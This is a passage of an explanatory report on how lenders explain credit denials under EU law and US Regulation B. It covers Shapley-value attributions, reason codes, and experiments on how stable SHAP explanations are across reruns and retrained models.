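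Article 111(2) could also delay the duties well past 2027. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider can keep supplying copies of an older system without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear from the text whether retraining a model on newer data changes its design. If retraining doesn't, a lender could retrain its model every month for years without bringing the system under the Act. New features or a different type of model would more clearly count as a design change.

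### Guidelines, standards and banking rules

Lenders still have little detailed guidance on how to comply. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19, 2026. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines help a lender work out whether its system is high-risk, but they do not cover how to explain a score.

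Harmonized standards could be more useful, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A provider therefore has no harmonized standard to follow when deciding how transparent a credit model must be under Article 13.

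In November 2025, the EBA published its comparison of the AI Act with existing EU banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to need some work to fit the two sets of rules together. The AI Act already lets banks meet some of its duties by complying with financial services law. For example, a bank can meet the duty to monitor a system by following that law's rules on internal governance.

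### When a score is itself a decision

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers credit models of every kind, including scorecards. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

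Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Applicants have to ask for it, and the company normally has one month to reply, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. (Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require similar information when the company collects the data, but at that point there is no decision to explain.)

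These rights used to have an obvious gap when a lender relied on a credit bureau's score. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, was decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The case arose after a German lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a credit bureau, and refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that the bureau could refuse to explain because it hadn't made the decision, while the lender couldn't explain because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

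The CJEU treated the score as a decision in its own right, which closed the gap. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars. No one disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. To conclude that a score was a decision, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Under the ruling, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, a bureau's score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

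The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions* (2024). A credit bureau whose scores are decisive must therefore qualify for one of the article's exceptions. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether a national law on scoring provides one. The German court had already expressed doubts, because that law regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

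Whether a lender draws "strongly" on a bureau's score still depends on the facts. A lender that automatically rejects everyone whose score is below 600 clearly does. If a lender feeds the score into its own model alongside dozens of other inputs, that model's output is more likely to be the decision, and the lender would have to explain it.

Decisions reviewed by staff are harder to classify. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops left decisions to staff, which could take those decisions outside Article 22. Data protection authorities don't accept a token sign-off as human involvement, and the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that Article 22 would probably still apply if a loan officer almost always followed the model. But SCHUFA involved two separate companies, and the CJEU did not decide how the test applies within a single company. The AI Act also creates an odd incentive, because the better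 a lender's staff fulfill their oversight role in individual cases, the less likely the decision is to be solely automated, and the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated their credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what information the bureau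 had to hand over.

The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision. Sending them only the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* adds that the company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

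So a lender that uses a boosted-tree model can't answer a request by sending thousands of trees or a general leaflet about how credit scoring works. The words "actually applied" come close to the US requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors the lender scored. But the CJEU expects more detail on how the data affected the decision. A US lender may write "credit utilization" without elaborating, while an EU applicant should be able to tell whether their utilization was too high or too low.

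The CJEU suggested that a lender could do this by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This differs from a feature attribution, as the invented applicant shows. Overdue payments (0.42) and utilization (0.24) are the two largest contributions, and a US notice would list them first. Suppose the applicant fixed both, and this removed exactly those amounts from the log-odds. The estimated risk would fall from 20 percent to about 11.4 percent, still above the 10 percent cutoff. The two leading reasons would be accurate, but fixing them would not get the applicant the loan. To give the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, the lender would have to find a set of changes that brings the risk down to 10 percent and check it by running the model again, because the effects of several changes rarely add up exactly in a complex model.

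The CJEU said this "could" be appropriate, so it isn't compulsory. A lender might satisfy the GDPR with a clear attribution that shows whether each factor counted for or against the applicant. The judgment does not require a ranking, a fixed number of reasons or a particular technical method.

### Trade secrets

A company can no longer refuse to explain a score just by calling its method a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that national law may not impose a blanket rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

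This procedure protects applicants against a blanket refusal, but it is slow for someone who needs a loan this month. It may be more useful to an applicant who suspects a serious error, or to a consumer group bringing a test case. For most requests, the company can probably avoid the conflict by explaining how it used the person's data without revealing the whole formula.

### A proposed change to Article 22

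In November 2025, alongside the amendments that became Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR. Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The proposed version would instead set out when companies may make them, and would specify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Online lenders could then rely on the contract exception more easily, since they would no longer have to show that human review was impracticable.

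The proposal keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and it doesn't rewrite Article 15(1)(h). But it would make it easier for companies to refuse access requests they consider abusive, including requests made for purposes other than data protection. A lender might try to use this to refuse an applicant who wants the explanation mainly for a dispute over the loan. Regulation 2026/1744 left Article 22 unchanged.

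### The Consumer Credit Directive

The newest right comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2225, whose rules apply from November 20, 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" deals, but not mortgages or loans for business purposes.

Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay. If the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

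The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in the GDPR. The right applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision and gives the score only moderate weight, so lenders can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. It also applies whether or not the model counts as AI, so it covers decisions that use an ordinary scorecard.

When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer promptly and, where relevant, disclose that the assessment used automated processing and that the consumer has a right to human review. It must explain the decision only if the consumer asks, and the directive sets no deadline for the explanation. If the rejection is based on a credit database, Article 19 also requires the lender to tell the consumer the result of the search, which database it used and what categories of data it took into account. This resembles the US duty to name the credit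 bureau, but the directive doesn't require a ranked list of key factors.

The older Mortgage Credit Directive requires lenders to tell mortgage applicants about a rejection and, where relevant, that it was based on automated processing, but it gives them no equivalent right to an explanation of the assessment. For that, they have to rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated, or on Article 86 of the AI Act once any decisions fall within its scope.

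The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by November 20, 2025. France, for example, did so by an ordinance in September 2025. Until a late country passes its law, consumers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Applicants with identical files may therefore have different rights in practice for some time, depending on where they live.

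### The EU duties compared with Regulation B

| Law | Trigger | Content | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | A provider supplies a high-risk scoring system | Instructions, including information for interpreting the output | With the system, from December 2, 2027 | Lender |
| AI Act, Article 26 | A lender uses the system to make or help make a decision about a person | The fact that the lender uses a high-risk system | No set deadline; from December 2, 2027 | Applicant |
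| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the system's output, which the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, no set deadline; probably no practical effect before December 2, 2027 | Applicant |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Which personal data the company used and how, in intelligible form | Within one month of a request, or three in some cases; applies now | Person scored |
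| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | On request, no set deadline; from November 20, 2026, through national law | Consumer |
| Regulation B | Adverse action, whether or not a model was involved | Specific principal reasons | With the notice, normally within 30 days of a complete application, or within 30 days of a request | Applicant, including businesses |

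## How is a score turned into the reasons on a notice?

Regulation B largely lets lenders decide how to choose the reasons, but both of the example methods it gives compare the applicant with other applicants, one factor at a time. A lender using a scorecard can make that comparison with only subtraction, but if the factors in a model interact, the lender also needs a rule for dividing their joint effects among them.

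### Subtraction on a scorecard

Suppose an applicant scores 100 points and the cutoff is 120. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cutoff. (Inquiries are lenders' requests to see someone's credit report, which usually follow applications for credit.)

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall |
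|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Utilization | 25 | 32 | 7 |
| Length of history | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 124 | 24 |

A notice with two reasons lists length of history and utilization. Raw points would be a poor guide for choosing the reasons. The applicant earned the fewest points on inquiries, but so did the people who narrowly passed, and their inquiry scores differ from the applicant's by only one point.

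Lenders also commonly measure how far an applicant's points for each factor fell below the maximum, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). Using this benchmark can rank the same factors in a different order.

Subtraction works here because a scorecard is additive: the points for one factor don't depend on the others.

### When factors interact

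Suppose a model lacks that property, and we use it to compare a declined applicant with an approved reference record. Replacing the reference's utilization with the applicant's adds 1 to the reference's log-odds of default. Replacing only its delinquency (overdue payments) adds 2. Replacing both adds 4, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate effects. If the reference had a 1 percent risk of default, the applicant's risk would be about 36 percent.

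The lender could credit each factor with what it adds to the reference by itself. That gives 1 for utilization and 2 for delinquency, which leaves 1 of the total of 4 unexplained. Or it could start from the applicant's record and reset one factor at a time. Resetting utilization lowers the total by 2 and resetting delinquency lowers it by 3, so the contributions add up to 5, more than the total of 4. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells credit models to lenders, calls this kind of method "drop one". Zest AI notes that it is common for logistic regression but rejects it for machine learning because it can't account for interactions.

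Shapley values avoid both problems by switching the factors one after another and averaging over the possible orders:

| Order of switching | Utilization adds | Delinquency adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization, then delinquency | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Delinquency, then utilization | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Delinquency is therefore the leading reason, and the two contributions account for the whole difference. For any number of factors *n*, the Shapley value of factor *k* is:

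φₖ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + k) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other factors, including the empty group, and *s* is the number of factors in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The second bracket is what factor *k* adds to the output when it is switched to the applicant's value after the factors in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those factors come before *k*. With two factors, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when *k* comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come in the middle.

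The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Two players with interchangeable effects get equal shares.
- A player's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

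Equal treatment requires that utilization and delinquency each get half of the extra 1 they produce together. This way of sharing a joint effect is a convention, and critics question whether it ranks reasons in the order most useful to applicants.

The order of switching makes no difference on a scorecard, so the lender in the earlier example would get the same shortfalls of 6, 7, 10 and 1 if it computed Shapley values against each person who narrowly passed and averaged the results. The calculation therefore extends one of Regulation B's examples to models that have no table of points. In the 2021 review *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, Hall, Cox and colleagues from the lender Discover, the software company H2O.ai and elsewhere judge that both of Regulation B's examples are generally in line with high-quality Shapley explanations. This is easy to show for an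 additive model, but there is no official result to compare with for a model with strong interactions.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) apply this formula to credit denials in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. They demonstrate it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten credit measures whose ranges come from real credit bureau data. Their neural network estimates the chance of default within 18 months. They constrained it so that, for six of the ten measures, a worse value never lowers the estimated risk. They set the cutoff at a 25 percent risk.

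The first step is to group inputs that overlap. Three of the ten measures describe past-due debts, two describe utilization, two describe balances and two count inquiries. Together with credit age (the time since the applicant's first loan or card), that makes five factors. Shanklin and colleagues describe these groups as factors that a lender can communicate to an applicant. Nair and colleagues agree that the groups are easier to explain, but their main reason for using them is technical. Switching overlapping inputs separately creates records unlike any in the data, where the model's estimates are unreliable. For instance, one declined applicant has accounts past due in both the last six months and the last twelve. If the software switches only the twelve-month measure, it produces an impossible record, with late accounts in the last six months but none in the last twelve.

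The next step is to choose an approved reference record. Nair and colleagues set each measure to its 75th percentile, which gives a record with an estimated risk of 1.6 percent. They also mention using medians, near-perfect values, or the point on the cutoff closest to the applicant. The arithmetic works with any approved record, but the choice can change the leading reason.

The software then computes "baseline" Shapley values, which means Shapley values against one fixed reference record. It runs the model on every mixture of the two records, taking each factor from either the applicant or the reference. Five factors give 2⁵, or 32, mixtures. The results for two declined applicants, in log-odds, are:

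| Factor | Applicant with 29.4 percent risk | Applicant with 85.8 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilization | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Past-due debts | 0 | 4.476 |

The last step is to rank the factors. For the applicant with a 29.4 percent risk, the main reasons are credit age and inquiries. For the applicant with an 85.8 percent risk, they are past-due debts and credit age. Without the grouping, the second applicant's two largest contributions would have been the number of accounts 30 days past due (1.850) and the total amount past due (1.712). A two-reason notice would then have listed nearly the same reason twice and left out credit age (1.565).

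A group's Shapley value is not always the sum of its members' values. The two inquiry measures have separate values of 1.010 and 0.186, which add up to 1.196, but their value as a group is 1.173. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov warn that lenders generally can't get a group's value by adding up the output of standard software, which calculates a value for each input separately. The difference is tiny here, but it could determine which of two nearly equal factors appears on the notice.

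### From factors to reason codes

Nair and colleagues stop at ranking the factors. To write a notice, the lender still has to turn each factor into words, usually with a lookup table that assigns inputs to reason codes. FinRegLab reports that some lenders take their codes from the sample list in Regulation B, while others, particularly larger institutions, have their legal and compliance staff write the codes. On the sample list, credit age would fit "limited credit experience", and past-due debts would fit "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". Utilization has no obvious match, so the lender has to write a code for it.

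The lookup table that assigns reason codes to inputs can change which reasons a notice lists, as well as their wording, even when the attribution is the same. Suppose a model has three late-payment inputs that share a code, with contributions of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12, and one input each for utilization (0.30) and credit age (0.25). If the lender ranks the inputs and then looks up their codes, a two-reason notice lists utilization and credit age. If the lender first adds up the contributions of inputs that share a code, late payments total 0.50, and the notice lists late payments and utilization.

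Inputs can be grouped because their values are correlated or because their meanings are similar. Hall and colleagues recommend grouping strongly correlated inputs, because many explanation methods are less accurate when they treat such inputs separately. *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, a post by the US online lender Upstart, describes a technique the company is developing that uses language software to group inputs with similar meanings. The two approaches will often produce the same groups, as they would for Nair and colleagues' three measures of past-due debt. But people who fall behind on payments also tend to have high utilization, so grouping by correlation could combine the two, and that group would be hard to describe in one specific phrase.

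The more inputs a model has, the more a lender must condense them into the reasons on a notice. FinRegLab compares a model with 15 inputs to one with 1,500 and notes that the larger model makes it easier for a lender to hide a factor it would rather not disclose. Broad reason codes also leave out detail that an applicant could use, so some lenders give more detail than the rules require, such as "too many credit card payments more than 30 days late".

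### Exact values and estimates

The number of mixtures doubles with each factor. Nair and colleagues consider their method practical for up to about 20 factors. Twenty factors require about a million runs of the model, and 50 would require more than a quadrillion.

Software can compute Shapley values more quickly for tree-based models. If a tree has at most four questions on the path to any endpoint, each path uses at most four inputs, so the software needs to consider no more than 16 combinations per endpoint, however many inputs the whole model has. A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, so the software can compute the Shapley values for each tree and add those up too. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP that does this, gives exact values without random sampling.

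"Exact" here means only that the values contain no sampling error. One version of TreeSHAP uses background records to fill in the inputs it has not yet switched, while another uses the proportions of training records that went down each branch. Each version calculates its own quantity exactly, but the two quantities can differ.

For neural networks and other models without such a shortcut, the software usually estimates the Shapley values. One method draws random orders of the inputs, switches the inputs one at a time in each order, and averages what each input adds. Another, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a random selection of the mixtures and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients are the estimates.

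In the example of utilization and delinquency, delinquency adds either 2 or 3, depending on the order. An average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of 2.5 by about 0.05, and halving that error would take 400 orders. An error of 0.05 doesn't matter when the other factor is at 1.5, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two factors at 0.13 and 0.12, like the invented applicant's short credit history and recent applications. FinRegLab warns that with too few samples, SHAP values can be so noisy that they don't reflect how the model behaves.

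Drawing the reference at random can also introduce chance, even when every calculation is exact. Sudjianto and Burakov divide a credit file into six groups of inputs, so each exact comparison takes 64 runs of the model. One of their setups compares each declined applicant with 50 records drawn at random from people who narrowly passed, then averages the results. A different draw would give a somewhat different average. To address this kind of chance, a 2021 patent application by Kamkar and Ward from ZestFinance (now Zest AI) describes software that compares the applicant with one approved applicant after another and produces a reason code only once a statistical test shows that the results have settled.

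### Which steps involve chance and which involve a choice

A less obvious choice is whether to calculate in log-odds or probabilities. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because developers usually fit credit models on that scale, but their method also works with probabilities. In the example of utilization and delinquency, delinquency accounts for 62.5 percent of the difference in log-odds but, if the reference has a 1 percent risk, only about 56 percent of the difference in probability. With more factors, changing the scale could alter their ranking.

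| Step | What the lender chooses | Where chance comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Group the inputs | Which inputs count as one factor | Nowhere |
| Set the reference | One record or a group, and how close to the cutoff | If the lender draws records at random |
| Set the scale | Log-odds or probability | Nowhere |
| Compute contributions | The method and, for estimates, the number of samples | If the method uses random sampling |
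| Rank the factors | How many to report | Nowhere |
| Assign reason codes | The wording, and which inputs share a code | Nowhere |

A lender can reduce the effect of chance by drawing more samples. It can also make the software repeat the same random draws every time, but this only repeats the same error. More computing doesn't correct a lender's choice of an odd reference or an unhelpful set of codes, and the software will return the same questionable reasons on every run.

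### Other ways to explain a score

**Integrated gradients** is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. The software moves in a straight line from the reference to the applicant, measures at many points how steeply the output rises with each input, and averages the slopes. It then multiplies each average by the change in that input to get the input's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference's, as Shapley values do, and the calculation uses no random sampling.

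In the running example, let *u* (utilization) and *d* (delinquency) go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. If the added log-odds are u + 2d + ud, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to utilization and 2.5 to delinquency, the same as the Shapley values. If they are u + 2d + u²d, it attributes about 1.67 and 2.33. The Shapley values remain 1.5 and 2.5 because they depend only on the outputs for the four mixed records, which are the same under both formulas. Integrated gradients is of little use for trees, because their output stays flat and then jumps.

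**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model around the applicant. The software creates random variations of the applicant's record and runs the credit model on them. It then fits the linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variations most similar to the applicant's record, and takes the reasons from its coefficients. Because the variations are random, the results can differ between runs. The lender also has to choose how wide an area around the applicant to cover. Nair and colleagues argue that LIME doesn't suit denials when the applicant and the approved reference are far apart, because a linear model may fit poorly over that distance.

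**Counterfactual explanations** describe changes that would have led to approval, which is the kind of information the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Suppose the cutoff in the example is 2.5 above the reference. The applicant, at 4, would pass by bringing either factor to the reference level, since delinquency alone adds 2 and utilization alone adds 1. A counterfactual could list either change, so the software needs a rule for choosing, such as the smallest change or the one easiest for the applicant. Nair and colleagues add that developers estimate the cutoff line from data, so the closest approved point is uncertain.

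**Models built to be readable** make most of this work unnecessary. In a generalized additive model, each input has its own curve and the score is the sum of the curves, so the lender can find each input's contribution by subtraction, as with a scorecard. Explainable boosting machines add a limited number of terms that combine two inputs. Nair and colleagues show how to divide each of these terms between its two inputs, by averaging each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched. Each term takes four small calculations, so a model with 50 inputs, which form 1,225 pairs, needs at most 4,900 calculations for these terms. Hall and colleagues review other designs, including short decision trees, lists of rules, and boosted trees in which risk can move in only one direction as an input rises. They expect business and legal staff to read some of these directly, while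 others would make sense only to specialists. Whether lenders lose accuracy by using such models is disputed.

### What lenders and vendors use

According to FinRegLab, lenders that only apply a cutoff to a purchased score usually rely on the reasons supplied with it. Lenders with their own regression models may use the model's coefficients or a scorecard method. In 2023 FinRegLab expected most lenders with machine-learning models, including models meant to be readable, to use a method like SHAP for their notices. It singled out SHAP as especially important in making machine-learning models usable for lending. FinRegLab based this assessment on interviews and on working groups with more than 75 experts, and gave no figures for how many lenders use each method.

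Less is known about individual lenders. *Wells touts new explainability technique for AI credit models*, a 2021 article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that a Wells Fargo team had begun deploying a new explanation technique for neural networks. Nair and colleagues had not yet published their procedure, and neither the article nor the later patent application shows that the bank uses it on real applicants.

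Most of the remaining detail comes from companies describing their own products. Upstart says it uses SHAP to produce the reasons on its notices. Zest AI says it uses exact Shapley values for tree-based models and integrated gradients for neural networks, groups the inputs into reasons, and doesn't use LIME. The credit bureau Equifax takes a different approach with NeuroDecision, a constrained neural network whose reason codes "emerge directly from the model", according to *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021). The paper compares codes based on points below the maximum with codes based on SHAP.

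Zest AI also claims that Shapley's mathematics is "the only defensible way" to explain machine-learning decisions, and that its own methods don't approximate the model. The second claim matters legally because the CFPB, in its withdrawn 2022 circular, warned about explanations that are only approximations. That claim is reasonable for exact tree values, which are computed from the model itself. But a lender that uses them has still chosen a reference and a rule for sharing joint effects. Zest AI also describes its methods as proprietary extensions of SHAP, so outsiders can't fully check them against the published formulas. When FinRegLab tested explanation tools on credit models, many SHAP-based tools performed well but some did not, so a lender has to test its own tool on its own model.

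## How much do the reasons shift between reruns, retrained models and similar applicants?

An exact calculation on a tree model can give the same reasons on every rerun, but one that relies on random sampling can give a different leading reason in a large share of reruns. Retraining the model can change an applicant's reasons even if the calculation involves no randomness, and a trivial difference in the applicant's file can also change them. The evidence comes from a few experiments on public datasets, none of which examined notices sent by an actual lender.

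### Rerunning the same calculation

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposed two indices that measure how much LIME's results vary between reruns, with credit risk as the practical example.

Hwang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of SHAP. Two of their four datasets cover credit, and the other two cover income and diabetes. The credit datasets are German Credit, with 988 loan applicants and 16 features, and Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers and 10 features. In Give Me Some Credit, 6.7 percent of the borrowers became seriously delinquent within two years. The team trained five kinds of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a basic neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adapted to tables of data.

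Chance can enter when the model is trained and again when the software explains it, so Hwang and colleagues gave each stage its own seed, the number that sets a program's random draws. To study reruns, they kept the trained model fixed and explained every test record five times, each time with a new background of 100 records. That is the background size SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. Five runs make ten pairs, and they checked how often the two runs in a pair agreed. The results for the transformer were:

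| Dataset | How the software chose the 100 records | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | At random | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Improved sampling | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| German Credit | At random | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| German Credit | Improved sampling | 4.9% | 10.1% |

The improved sampling method, "compress then explain", picks 100 records that together resemble the full data as closely as possible. It helped on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, but the top feature still changed in almost a third of pairs.

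Ten features give only 1,024 mixtures of applicant and reference values, few enough for the software to cover them all. The shifts on Give Me Some Credit therefore seem to come almost entirely from which 100 borrowers each run drew. A random draw of 100 contains about seven borrowers who became delinquent on average, but one draw could easily have four and the next nine, which changes the group the applicant is compared with.

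These percentages are not error rates for denial notices. Hwang and colleagues generated explanations for every borrower in the test data, most of whom were low risks that a lender would probably approve. They also ranked features by absolute size, so the top feature could be one in the borrower's favor, which a notice would never list. Among people a lender would decline, the rate could be higher or lower than 42.9 percent.

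### Small changes in the numbers, large changes in the order

A common way to compare two explanations is to square the change in each feature's contribution, add up the squares and take the square root. By this distance measure, the reruns looked almost perfectly stable. Hwang and colleagues compared each distance with the one they would expect between two explanations that divide up the same total partly at random. The share of pairs above this benchmark rounded to zero for every model in every dataset.

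The order of the features was much less steady. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features changed in 49 percent of pairs for the transformer with random backgrounds. Across all five models and three sampling methods, the figure ranged from 10 to 65 percent. The transformer's top two changed in 52.6 percent of pairs, so the instability involved more than third and fourth place swapping.

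Distance measures how far the contributions moved, but the reasons in a notice depend on their order. If short credit history (0.13) and recent applications (0.12) swap values in the invented applicant's file, the distance is only 0.014, but the third reason changes. The benchmark was also lenient for this dataset. For ten features, its formula gives a minimum of about 0.125, measured in probability. Most borrowers in Give Me Some Credit have a low risk of default, so their contributions are small, and explanations from random backgrounds were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from the result with the full training data. Contributions that small can change order completely while the distance stays far below 0.125.

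The same arithmetic explains why the reasons for a confident prediction can be unstable. Hwang and colleagues compared people whose estimated risk was below 10 or above 90 percent with people between 40 and 60 percent. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain group. But on Give Me Some Credit, the feature rankings from several models shifted at least as much for the confident group as for the uncertain one. If someone's risk is 3 percent, the explanation may have only a few percentage points to divide among ten features, so the differences between their contributions are tiny.

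The reasons for a denial can vary even when the estimated risk is high. "Alice", the German applicant whose two explanations had no top-three feature in common, had a 94 percent estimated chance of being a bad risk. Across her five runs, savings status ranked from first to fourth, credit history from third to eleventh, and existing credit lines from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. Alice is an extreme case. The median applicant in the German data had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

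### Why a K-means background is steadier but drifts

Hwang and colleagues used k-means clustering to condense the background data into 100 averages, called cluster centers. These centers hardly change from run to run, so the explanations hardly change either.

Hwang and colleagues also checked each kind of explanation against one that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons with K-means. With random backgrounds the figure was 6 percent, and with the improved sampling method 16 percent. Across all five models, K-means differed in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons. (The figures for the neural networks are less reliable, because some of the models gave slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs.)

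A cluster center averages many borrowers, so its combination of values may not match any real person. Someone with no late payments and someone with six might average to a center with three, and a tree that splits at one late payment would treat that center very differently from the first borrower. K-means makes the comparison with these centers in much the same way each time. At least for this decision tree, a lender would get closer to the full-data result with a single random draw than with k-means, even though random draws produce differing results more often.

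### Tree models with exact calculation

Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose versions of SHAP for all five models to compare them fairly. A lender with an XGBoost model would more likely use TreeSHAP, an exact calculation that should give the same result each time. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran it ten times on the same input and found no variation.

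Even with TreeSHAP, the reasons could vary between runs if the background were drawn at random. The calculations on Give Me Some Credit already covered every combination of features, so replacing them with TreeSHAP would not have removed the variation. Random and improved backgrounds changed the top three in at least 10 percent of pairs for every model in that dataset, including the tree models. With TreeSHAP, the reasons repeat exactly only if the lender keeps the background fixed or uses the version that relies on the training records in each branch instead.

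Larger backgrounds reduce the problem. With 1,600 random records instead of 100, the transformer's top three features on Give Me Some Credit changed in 19 percent of pairs, down from 49 percent. Using all 313 training records on the small diabetes dataset almost eliminated the differences. On German Credit, the top three for the neural networks still changed in roughly 9 to 13 percent of pairs with all 790 training records. Sixteen features make 65,536 mixtures, and the software ran only 1,024 of them, so some randomness remained whatever the background.

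Using more background records also takes more computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once with 100 background records, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion, 1,600 records would take under three minutes per person. That is slow for a research project that needs tens of thousands of explanations, but probably acceptable for a lender that needs one per denial and has up to 30 days to send it.

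Models with many inputs may be harder to stabilize. On a heart dataset with 278 features, two neural networks gave a different top feature in 34 to 38 percent of pairs, and a different top three in 78 to 84 percent. This is weak evidence about credit, but some credit models have even more inputs, and a fixed number of samples covers a much smaller share of the possible mixtures when there are many inputs.

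### Retraining on the Taiwanese card data

Even perfectly repeatable explanations can change when the model changes. For *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models, with the same settings but different random seeds, to predict default among 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models performed almost equally well, with nearly all of them within about a quarter of a percentage point of the median accuracy of 79.5 percent.

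For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all the accounts and ranked the 79 features by the totals. They measured agreement between the 100 rankings with Kendall's W:

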